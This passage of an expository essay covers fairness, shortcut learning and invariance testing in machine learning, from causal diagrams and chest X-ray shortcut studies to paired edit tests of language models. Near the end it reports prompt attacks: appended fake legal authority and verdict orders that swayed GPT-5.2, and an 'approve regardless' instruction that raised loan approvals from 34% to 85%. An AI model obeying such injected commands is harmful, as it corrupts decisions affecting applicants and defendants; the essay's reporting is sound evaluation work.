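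The team simulated 6,000 patients from this diagram and compared five ways of building the predictor. One was a common fairness method, which left out age and penalised the model for any difference between the two age groups' average predictions. Lab results and insurance type both vary with age, so the penalty made the model rely less on both. A larger share of the remaining variation in its predictions then came from the hospital artifact, which a robust model should ignore.

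A predictor that used only lab results and the hospital's identity did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method did best on robustness, measured in a hospital left out of training. Its developers trained it on data from several simulated hospitals. They only had to know that insurance type was a proxy for age and didn't need the full diagram.

The simulation shows that selective invariance can work when the diagram is right. It is weak evidence about real systems, because the researchers wrote the equations that generated the simulated patients and gave the causal predictor the matching diagram. They acknowledge this, and also that the causal predictor's perfect explainability score follows from how they defined the score. The causal predictor also had the advantage of being the only one to receive the hospital's identity directly.

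Even a correct diagram doesn't show which pathways are acceptable. In the simulation's equations, insurance type and lab results affect readmission with the same coefficient, 1.5, so both are relevant by the causal standard. Binkyte and colleagues block the insurance pathway because they treat it as unfair. Whether that is right depends on how the prediction is used. Blocking the pathway would protect patients in the age group with the riskier type of insurance if an insurer used the prediction to set prices. But if a hospital used it to decide who gets a follow-up call, blocking the pathway would hide part of those patients' risk, and some of them would miss a call they needed.

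### When the causal model is unknown or disputed

Outside a simulation, developers rarely know the correct diagram. Experts who draw one rely on their own judgement, and software that infers one from data depends on assumptions that may be false. A wrong diagram leads to wrong invariances. For example, a developer who leaves out an arrow from sex to heart symptoms may train a model to ignore the patient's sex, which a cardiologist would want to know.

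Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection to diagrams that include categories such as sex. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It appeared in the overall figures because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The usual diagram has a direct arrow from sex to admission, which represents discrimination, and a second pathway through the choice of department.

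Treating these pathways differently makes sense only if they are separate mechanisms, so that someone could in principle change one without changing the other. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumes sex is a bodily trait that exists independently of social facts and causes them. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, people need to agree on what makes up the category before they can debate which differences in treatment are fair.

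*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) takes the opposite view, that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. It cites experiments that change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (2022) likewise distinguishes changing an attribute from changing how others perceive it. This distinction largely answers the objection for tests that change a name or pronoun in a prompt, because they change only what the model reads. The objection still applies when a lender must decide whether to use income or occupation, which are closely connected with sex in applicants' lives.

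Binkyte and colleagues answer the practical difficulty by arguing that a partial diagram can be enough. They add that developers can also do without one by training a model on data from varied settings, or on copies of records with one detail changed. They concede that these methods also need assumptions. If every hospital in the training data shares the same misleading pattern, the model may learn to treat that pattern as reliable. Where people disagree about values, Binkyte and colleagues claim only that a causal model makes the choice explicit. This claim is much weaker than the paper's title, which calls causality "the Solution", but it is easier to defend.

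A developer can also test a system under several rival causal models. *Counterfactual Fairness* mentions a way to enforce approximate fairness under all of them, and *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) recommends a similar check when practitioners disagree about how features change together. They need to settle which model is right only if a lending system passes under some plausible models and fails under others.

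### Who should decide

Developers decide by default which details count as irrelevant, because they can't test for invariance without a list of details to change. They know the system best, but they also benefit from choosing a test that their product can pass. Professions are better placed to say which details matter, such as which symptoms should change a treatment. Their judgement is less decisive when their members don't follow the profession's own rules in practice, as the judges didn't in the war-crimes case.

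A regulator can set one list of irrelevant details for everyone, but the list may not last. The CFPB has removed the effects test from the US lending regulation, where it had been since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which argues that the removal contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. The CFPB adopted the change as proposed after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the regulator, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A lender that stops testing for unintended effects now may have to resume later.

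The people affected often have the least say in which details count as irrelevant, even though they may know things the others don't. Speakers of a dialect, for instance, know which of its phrases an outsider is likely to misread. Those affected are also harmed when a list is wrong, which gives them a strong claim to be involved in the moral questions. Clinical questions are better left to clinicians, within legal limits. Whoever decides, the developer should publish the list and the standard behind each entry, because a contract that promises invariance means little unless it names the details it covers.

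When nobody specifies which details are irrelevant, the choice tends to follow whatever is easiest to test. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assumed a fair model would treat social groups alike. One reason they give is convenience, since a researcher only has to swap the group and see whether the output changes. But treating groups differently is sometimes legitimate or required by law. The US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may in some circumstances restrict its search for an executive director to Jews.

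Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which called for treating groups differently. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, which looked almost perfectly fair on two popular older benchmarks, rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones, where guessing would score 0.33. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but an instruction to "be unbiased" still doesn't specify which differences should count.

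## How models come to rely on irrelevant features, and what invariance guarantees

A developer can publish a careful list of irrelevant details and still produce a model that uses them, because ordinary training treats those details like any other part of the input.

### How training produces shortcuts

To build a model that reads scans, developers collect scans with known answers, called *labels*, such as "sick" or "healthy". Training software runs the model on a batch of scans and computes the *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. It then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Giving more weight to a feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, so the model comes to rely on such features, whether they are a shadow on the lung or a hospital's marker in the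 corner of the scan.

A *spurious feature* is an irrelevant detail that happens to predict the right answer in the training data. Researchers call reliance on such features *shortcut learning*. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) traces spurious features to confounding and selection. *Confounding* means a common cause affects both the detail and the label. If a hospital scans its weakest patients in bed with a portable machine that stamps a marker on the image, serious illness makes both the marker and pneumonia more likely. *Selection* means the detail and the label affect which cases get into the data. Suppose a database includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will predict a high rating in the database, even if horror films in general are no better.

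Models can also learn to rely on traces of doctors' own decisions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the label well in training, but a model that helps with diagnosis would see the lesion before anyone had marked it.

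Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and a marker appears on 80% of the sick patients' scans and 20% of the healthy patients' scans. A model that answers "sick" whenever the marker is present is right for 80% of each group. At a second hospital, where the marker is unrelated to disease and appears on half of all scans, the same model is right only 50% of the time. A model that uses only the lungs in the scan is right for 75% of each group at both hospitals, but it scores five points lower than the marker model when both are tested at the first hospital.

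A model that uses both clues does no better at the second hospital. If the clues make their mistakes independently, a lung sign multiplies the odds of disease by three and a marker by four, so the marker determines the answer whenever they disagree. The best model for the first hospital's data would use the lungs to set its confidence, but its yes/no answer would always follow the marker. It would score 80% at the first hospital and 50% at the second, the same as the model that uses only the marker. Evidence that a model uses the lungs therefore doesn't show that it can do without the marker.

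### Two chest X-ray studies

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found much the same thing in real hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

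The team scored its models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Much of the model's AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test came from telling the two hospitals apart. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the pooled test. A network the team trained to identify an image's source was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals.

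One clue to which hospital an image came from was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to show left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

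| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the model did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The improvement is well established, but the decline is less certain because the Indiana images included only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap.

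Many early COVID-19 detectors had close to worst-case training data, with all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Models trained on these images had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but 0.76 on images from hospitals in Spain. They also trained models on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, but the AUC still fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they tested these models on the first set.

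They then pasted the left/right marker from a positive image onto a negative one, which raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The reverse marker swap lowered the positive image's score, but the estimated probability stayed at about 99%, so the marker was a strong clue but not the only one.

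A good score at a new hospital doesn't prove that a model has no shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from almost anywhere. If men were more likely to have COVID-19 in both the training data and the new hospital's data, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still score well on both.

### The same fault in newer models

Researchers have since found signs of shortcuts in models that learn from images and text together. One well-studied shortcut involves *pneumothorax*, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A model that looks for the drain finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Zech and colleagues warned that in an emergency department such a model might miss new patients, who don't have a drain yet.

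Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with written reports. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax when the patients who had it also had chest drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, is not reassuring, because it detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset. The gaps suggest that the models used the drains as a shortcut but don't prove it, since the collapsed lung may also be more or less visible in patients with drains than in those without.

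A later study of one of the six, MedCLIP, found a much smaller gap. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the model's internal signals and got an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. An older network, cited for comparison, had scored 0.940 and 0.770. But software had labelled the healthy patients' images for drains, and when the team looked at five images, three labelled drain-free had one. With labels this unreliable, the small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP is safer.

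General-purpose models can rely on shortcuts in the text, such as clues in a question or its answer options. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research study of six leading models, found that they often answered questions about medical images correctly without the images. Erasing the disease from an image can also leave a model's answer unchanged, according to *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026). *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) concludes that accuracy on standard medical benchmarks overstates how well models reason about images.

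*RoentMod* (2025) argues that models trained to predict many diagnoses at once may also use one finding as a shortcut for predicting another, because the two often occur in the same patients. This shortcut is harder to rule out than a marker, since a doctor may also use one disease as evidence of another.

### Models with the same score can behave differently

In the marker example, the shortcut raises the model's score on the hospital's own data, but a model can also learn a shortcut that doesn't improve its score. Suppose the marker appeared on exactly the scans that show a shadow on the lung. A model that relied on the marker and a model that relied on the shadow would then agree on every scan in the hospital, so no test on the hospital's data could distinguish them. Which model a developer got might depend on the random numbers used to start training.

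D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on new test cases from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They looked for this by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

Fifty image classifiers trained this way averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

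D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in medical models. Ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the team calculated that its size was unlikely to explain the difference. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions also differed in accuracy on one skin type by more than chance would easily explain, although the team treats that result as exploratory.

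Language models showed the effect too. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and tested how well each identified whom a pronoun referred to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the versions differed widely in how closely their guesses about the gender of people in various jobs followed US employment statistics, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. These correlations had little to do with accuracy, so a model could do the task well without relying heavily on gender.

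These are old models, but the problem matters for any product that its developer retrains. An updated model could start relying on a shortcut and still score the same on the usual test, so that score doesn't justify trusting the model on cases unlike those in the test. Developers therefore need to test each new version under the conditions in which it will be used, even if they haven't changed the training procedure.

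Underspecification can also be useful, because when several models perform equally well in the setting they were trained in, a developer can choose one that ignores the irrelevant detail without losing accuracy there. In the marker example, by contrast, ignoring the marker would lower accuracy by five points.

### Defining invariance and detecting it in ordinary data

Veitch and colleagues give invariance a precise definition. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the true label, $Z$ the irrelevant detail and $f$ the model. They write $X(z)$ for the input that would have existed if the detail had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

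$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for every pair of values $z$ and $z'$, apart from exceptions with probability zero. In the scan example, $X(z)$ and $X(z')$ are the same patient's scan with and without the marker. A tester who has both versions can compare the two outputs directly.

Usually nobody has both versions of a scan, because each scan in a hospital's archive either has the marker or doesn't. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what statistical pattern an invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

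A disease causes changes in a scan, so here the label causes the input. An invariant model's predictions must therefore be independent of the marker *within each label*, which Veitch and colleagues write as $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$. Among sick patients, the predictions must have the same distribution for scans with and without the marker, and likewise among healthy patients.

With online reviews, the input can cause the label, because people read a review's text before voting on whether it is helpful. Suppose the irrelevant detail is whether the review is positive or negative. If confounding alone links this to the number of "helpful" votes, for example because book reviewers are more positive and book buyers vote more often, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the detail overall, written $f(X) \perp Z$. If selection alone creates the link, the predictions must instead be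 independent of the detail among reviews with the same label, but only if the link is *purely spurious*. This means that once the detail is known, only the part of the text that it does not affect helps to predict the votes.

Testing for the wrong pattern can make a good model look bad. In the scan example, 80% of the scans with the marker come from sick patients, so the model that reads only the lungs calls 65% of them sick, but only 35% of the scans without the marker. A tester who expected equal rates would wrongly conclude that the model uses the marker. When the detail is race or sex, the two patterns match two definitions of fairness, *demographic parity* (equal rates overall) and *equalised odds* (equal rates within each label). Veitch and colleagues show that a counterfactually fair model must satisfy one or the other, depending on the causal structure.

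Every invariant model shows the right pattern, but so do some models that are not invariant. One reason is that the pattern is measured over groups, where changes to individual answers can cancel out, while invariance requires each person's answer to stay the same. Suppose removing the marker changes the answer from "sick" to "healthy" for ten sick patients, and from "healthy" to "sick" for ten other sick patients. The model still catches the same share of sick patients, even though its answers for these twenty depended on the marker.

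A model could treat the two markers in a hospital's archive alike and still react to a third that the archive doesn't contain. An unrecorded common cause of a marker and the rest of the image can also hide the marker's influence. Veitch and colleagues consider these omissions a basic limit of data whose inputs nobody has edited.

### When the best invariant model stays the best

Suppose a developer looks at every model that is invariant to the marker and picks the one with the lowest average loss at home. Veitch and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, no other invariant model has a lower average loss in the new setting. The developer can therefore choose the model without any data from there. The conditions are:

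- The same causal relationships hold in both settings, and only the confounding or selection that links the detail to the label may change.
- Each label is equally common in both settings.
- The loss is squared error or cross-entropy, which are two standard formulas.
- The label causes the input. If the input causes the label instead, the link between detail and label must be purely spurious and come from either selection or confounding, but not both. With confounding, the hidden common cause must also simply add to the input's effect on the label, without changing that effect.

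The second condition often fails in medicine. Pneumonia labels were more than 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as in Indiana. To see why this matters, take a third hospital where only 5% of patients are sick. The model that reads the lungs is still right 75% of the time, but a model that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time. That model is invariant to the marker, and to everything else, so the most accurate invariant model is now one that never finds a sick patient. (The theorem is about loss, not accuracy, but the loss has a similar problem, because probabilities that are correct at one disease rate are wrong at another.)

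The first condition excludes other common changes. For example, if the new hospital's scanner makes lungs look different, the theorem does not apply, however well the model ignores markers.

The theorem also compares invariant models only with one another. A model that uses the detail may do better in some settings, as the marker model does at home. Veitch and colleagues ask which model has the best worst case across all the settings that meet the first two conditions. That model is not always invariant, because an invariant model must ignore everything the detail affects, including parts that would be useful everywhere. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more thorough review, and the thoroughness may help readers, but a model that must ignore enthusiasm can't take it into account.

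The best invariant model has the best worst-case performance if the link is purely spurious and every value of the detail occurs with more than one label. In the marker example, the lung model is safer because it would still be right 75% of the time at a hospital where the marker appeared on 20% of sick and 80% of healthy patients, while the marker model would be right only 20% of the time. The early COVID-19 datasets did not meet the condition about labels. Every image from one source was positive and every image from the other was negative, so the effect of the source could not be separated from the effect of the disease using those data.

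### Training a model to ignore a detail

The simplest remedy is to collect data in which the irrelevant detail doesn't predict the label. In an interview with Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. When Zech balanced the training data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored almost the same in Indiana as at those two hospitals. Adding more hospitals can make the problem worse if their disease rates differ, because the model can then use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

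Careful curation can also help keep shortcuts out of a dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* searched four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast that a model could use to predict the label. It found them in a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three that medical professionals had curated.

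Another method is to train on edited pairs. The developer copies each training case and changes only an irrelevant detail, such as replacing a man's name with a woman's, while keeping the label. The developer can then add the copies as extra training examples or penalise the model for answering the two versions differently. This targets invariance in individual cases, which similar patterns across groups don't guarantee. But realistic edits are hard to make for many kinds of text, and a model may learn to ignore the edits it has seen without ignoring similar ones.

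Developers who can't make edited pairs can penalise the statistical pattern instead. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to minimise

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{dependence penalty}$$

The penalty measures how much the model's predictions differ between cases with and without the detail, either overall or within each label. The developer sets $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty. The method needs no edited examples, but someone has to know about the detail and record it for the training cases, which can be difficult. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to find that Mount Sinai's emergency department stored its scans in inverted colours.

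In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial clue in product reviews by altering common words, such as turning "the" into "thexxxxx", and trained models to predict the star rating. They measured the flip rate, the share of cases where the prediction changed when they switched the clue. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the correct penalty here is the one applied within each label. It reduced the flip rate to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the overall penalty. Strong versions of the overall penalty also reduced accuracy.

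In another experiment, the models predicted whether readers would find a review helpful. The researchers arranged the training data so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful. An ordinary model did worse than chance on data where the figures were 80% and 20%. Models with the correct penalty did much better there, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. On a related task, a model with the wrong penalty was more sensitive to the irrelevant detail than one with no penalty.

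Even the correct penalty can make a model useless if it is too strong. On a task where models judged whether one sentence contradicted another, a moderate penalty made them much more accurate on the group of cases they had handled worst, and only slightly less accurate overall. With a very strong penalty, the model gave the same answer to every question.

For language models, the irrelevant detail is often the wording of the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Sadrieh (2026) at the University of Potsdam, compares several ways of training models to give equally good answers however someone words the task. The simplest is to include several paraphrases of each instruction in the training data. Other methods penalize the model when its outputs or internal representations differ between paraphrases.

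Sadrieh found that the paraphrases partly work against one another during training. Each paraphrase yields its own suggested adjustment to every parameter, and for 57% of the parameters at least two paraphrases pushed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the suggestions, and about a fifth of their total size cancels out. Sadrieh's two new methods keep only the suggestions that agree with the dominant direction. If three paraphrases suggest changing a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, the ordinary average is about +1.3, while averaging only the positive suggestions gives +2.5. (The methods also discard some suggestions beforehand, either the smallest ones or a random selection.)

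Across four models, the new methods nearly halved how much results on the same example varied between wordings, with little loss of accuracy. This held when training could adjust all of a model's parameters. Ordinary training on paraphrases improved average accuracy the most but did not reliably reduce the variation. The methods that penalised differences between paraphrases did poorly because their gains did not carry over from the training data to the test data. A developer who reports that a model "was trained for consistency" has therefore said little about how it will treat new wordings. Sadrieh's tests varied only the wording of the instructions, so they don't show whether the same training would stop a triage assistant from reacting to a patient's typos or tone.

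## Ignoring irrelevant details while responding to the ones that matter

An invariance score means little without a score for sensitivity to relevant changes. A lending system that denied every application would be perfectly invariant, since no typo, tone of voice or hardship story would change its decision, but it would be useless. To measure sensitivity, a tester edits a detail so that the right answer changes, and checks whether the system's answer changes with it.

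### Scoring both kinds of edit

A loan case from Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, shows how the scores work together. The lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right answer is "deny". Suppose a tester makes two edited versions of many such applications. One changes only the tone. The other raises the credit score to 700, so that the right answer becomes "approve". Five simple systems would get these results:

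| System | Same answer after the change of tone | Different answer after the change of credit score | Right answer after the change of credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Denies every original, approves every edited version | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Applies the threshold backwards | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Applies the threshold correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

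The top three systems change their answers as often after a change of tone as after a change of credit score, so they don't distinguish between the two. A tester can detect this by subtracting the flip rate after irrelevant edits from the flip rate after relevant ones, which gives zero for all three. The system that applies the threshold backwards passes this check but gets every decision wrong, so the tester also has to know whether the new answer is right.

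Real models sometimes give constant answers too. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five models whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and damages can fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both models were consistent, but they would give a client opposite advice. Changing irrelevant details would reveal little about GPT-5, since its answer never varied. A better test would change a fact that should matter, such as whether damages can fully compensate the other side.

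Researchers in image recognition encountered this problem earlier and called it *excessive invariance*. In 2018, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues showed that they could change what an image depicted without changing a classifier's internal signals, and therefore its answer. Later work found that training a model to ignore small changes can make the problem worse. A model that reads handwritten digits may, for example, still answer "3" after someone changes the 3 into a 5.

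### One changed word in a programming exercise

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for excessive invariance in language models that write code. They took 50 exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and made up to ten successive edits to each. In one series they deleted more and more of the text. In another, they had a model replace words that determine what the program should do, such as changing "max" to "min". They then had six models write programs for the edited exercises and ran those programs on the tests for the *original* exercises. A program that still passes those tests after "max" has become "min" probably solves the original exercise rather than the edited one.

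After the swaps, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests. The models seem to have recognised a familiar exercise and reproduced its usual solution. One clue was the name of the function they had to write, which often describes the task. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral word, the pass rate after swaps fell to 34%.

Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as cases where the model adapted. This is generous, because a program that crashed or solved neither version of the exercise also failed the original tests and so counted as adapting. The models failed roughly one in ten of the exercises even before any edits. The 54% is also an average over up to ten successive swaps. By the tenth, most models passed the original tests less than 30% of the time, so they must have missed the earlier, smaller changes more often than the average suggests.

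The deletion results are harder to interpret. With the function name intact, models still passed about 85% of the time after losing most of the text. (The paper reports a 90% loss, but it describes each step as deleting 10% of the *remaining* words, and ten such steps would remove only about 65%.) Ismailov and Asanova call this over-robustness, because a model with so little information should arguably ask what the user wants. But a human programmer given a garbled note with a clear title might also guess sensibly, and the models' guesses were usually right.

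In another series, the researchers replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. One exercise is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". When they changed "characters" to "morphemes" (units of meaning such as "un-" or "-ing"), one model repeated the new word in its explanation, but all six models still split the text at the spaces, as in the original exercise. More generally, over half of the explanations that changed substantially came with code that still passed the original tests. A user who read only the explanation could easily believe that the model had taken the change into account.

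These models date from the first half of 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. LeetCode is also an extreme case, because its exercises and solutions are widely available online. A model is less likely to have memorised the answer to a loan application, but it may still treat an unusual application like the common one it resembles.

### Paired tests for criminal law

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents paired tests for Chinese criminal law. The model reads the facts of a case and lists the articles of the criminal code that apply. Some edits should not change the list, such as paraphrasing the facts, changing the defendant's wealth or adding an irrelevant expert opinion. Others should change it, such as making an intentional act negligent, moving the stolen amount across a threshold or adding facts that show the defendant acted in self-defence.

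Let $x$ be the original case, $\tau(x)$ the edited case and $f$ the model. The two measures are

$$\text{Inv}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{I}\{f(x) = f(\tau(x))\}\right]$$

for edits that should not change the answer, and

$$\text{Align}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{I}\{f(\tau(x)) \neq f(x)\}\right]$$

for edits that should. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over all the edited cases. Invariance is therefore one minus the flip rate.

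The alignment formula counts any change as a success. If an edit turns a theft into a robbery and the model switches from theft to fraud, the model gets full marks. Chen and colleagues therefore also report *statute correctness*, the share of these edited cases in which the model lists exactly the right articles. The table compares GPT-5.2 on its own with LexGuard, a system they built around GPT-5.2:

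| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment under should-change edits | 0.743 | 0.835 |
| Statute correctness after those edits | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Invariance under should-not-change edits | 0.057 | 0.260 |

(An appendix defines alignment differently, as the average match with the correct articles in cases where the answer should change. If the published scores follow that definition, they already include some credit for being right.)

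An invariance of 0.057 means that GPT-5.2 changed its list of articles in about 94% of the cases where it should have kept it. The edits were attacks, in which the researchers appended text such as a made-up legal authority or an order to reach a particular verdict, so the figure doesn't show that a typo would have the same effect. The scoring was also strict, because adding or dropping a single article counted as a change, and cases in the two collections have about five applicable articles on average.

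Other figures in the study suggest that GPT-5.2 did poorly on these cases even without an attack. It was right both before and after the attack in only 0.8% of cases. The attacks made about 56% of its correct answers wrong, which implies that it gave the exact list in only about 2% of cases before the attack. A model that is so rarely right might well give a different list if someone ran the same case twice. A comparison with repeat runs, or with harmless text of the same length, would show how much of the change came from the attacks.

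LexGuard is designed to keep irrelevant details from affecting the result. It translates each article of the code into logical conditions, such as who acted, with what intent and with what harm. Two copies of the language model then extract facts from the case, one as prosecutor and one as defence lawyer, and a *solver*, a program that checks logical formulas, works out which articles' conditions the facts satisfy. The formulas don't mention wealth or ethnicity, so two cases with the same extracted facts get the same result. But misleading text can still influence the language model when it extracts the facts, which may be why LexGuard changed its answer in about 74% of the attacked cases.

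### Hardship stories and a credit score

Chun and Elkins tested whether emotional stories sway models that have explicit rules to apply. They wrote nine cases, three each in lending, emergency triage and academic grade appeals, and gave every case one right answer under its rules. Each case came in 18 versions, making 162 prompts. In the loan case, with its credit score of 672 and threshold of 680, the versions were of three kinds:

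- **Emotional:** the prompt adds a vivid story about insecure housing and personal danger.
- **Neutral:** the prompt adds a passage on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden, within 10% of the story's length.
- **Evidence:** the credit score rises to 700, so the right answer changes from "deny" to "approve".

The neutral text is a *neutral control*. Extra text might change a model's answer whatever it is about, so comparing the emotional version with the bare application would mix the effect of emotion with the effect of length. The evidence version is a *positive control*, a change that should affect the answer. If the evidence didn't change the answer either, the story's lack of effect would show only that the model was rigid. The stories had three levels of intensity and were written in both eloquent and fragmentary prose.

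Eight models took part, among them GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and several smaller open models. Their approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with an emotional story than with neutral text, with a margin of error from −1.7 to +1.4 points. Chun and Elkins express the difference as *Cohen's h*, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

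They report an $h$ of 0.003, against 0.3 to 0.8 in studies of people. If the approval rate starts at 34%, roughly the models' rate in one of the follow-up tests, an $h$ of 0.003 changes it by about a seventh of a percentage point. An $h$ of 0.3 would raise it to about 49%, and 0.8 to about 73%.

The flip rate was also low, with decisions differing in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%). The changes split almost evenly between approvals and denials. Sampling was on, so at least some of these differences were probably ordinary variation between runs.

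The models responded correctly to 82.2% of the evidence changes, but the rate varied widely by subject. They passed 97% to 100% of the time in the lending and triage cases that had this check, and only 44% and 55% of the time in two grade appeals that depended on judging documents. The finding is therefore strong for lending and triage, where the same models ignored the story and responded to changes in the evidence, and weaker for the grade appeals.

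The prompts told the models to ignore personal stories, so the experiment may have tested only whether they follow instructions. When Chun and Elkins removed that instruction, the difference in approval rates was still only 1.0 point. When they then removed the rules against considering such stories and placed the story among the facts of the case, the difference rose to 2.4 points, with a margin of error from −1.1 to +5.8. This is compatible with no effect, but also with one large enough to matter to a lender. In a test of three deliberately ambiguous cases, one was a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress". The difference there was 8.2 points, again with a margin that included zero. Stories may have more influence where the rules leave more room for judgement.

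The same models were easy to sway with a direct command. When the researchers put an instruction to approve regardless at the top of the prompt, the approval rate rose from 34% to 85%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 effectively ignored the instruction. A model's resistance to a sad story is therefore not evidence that it will resist a direct command.

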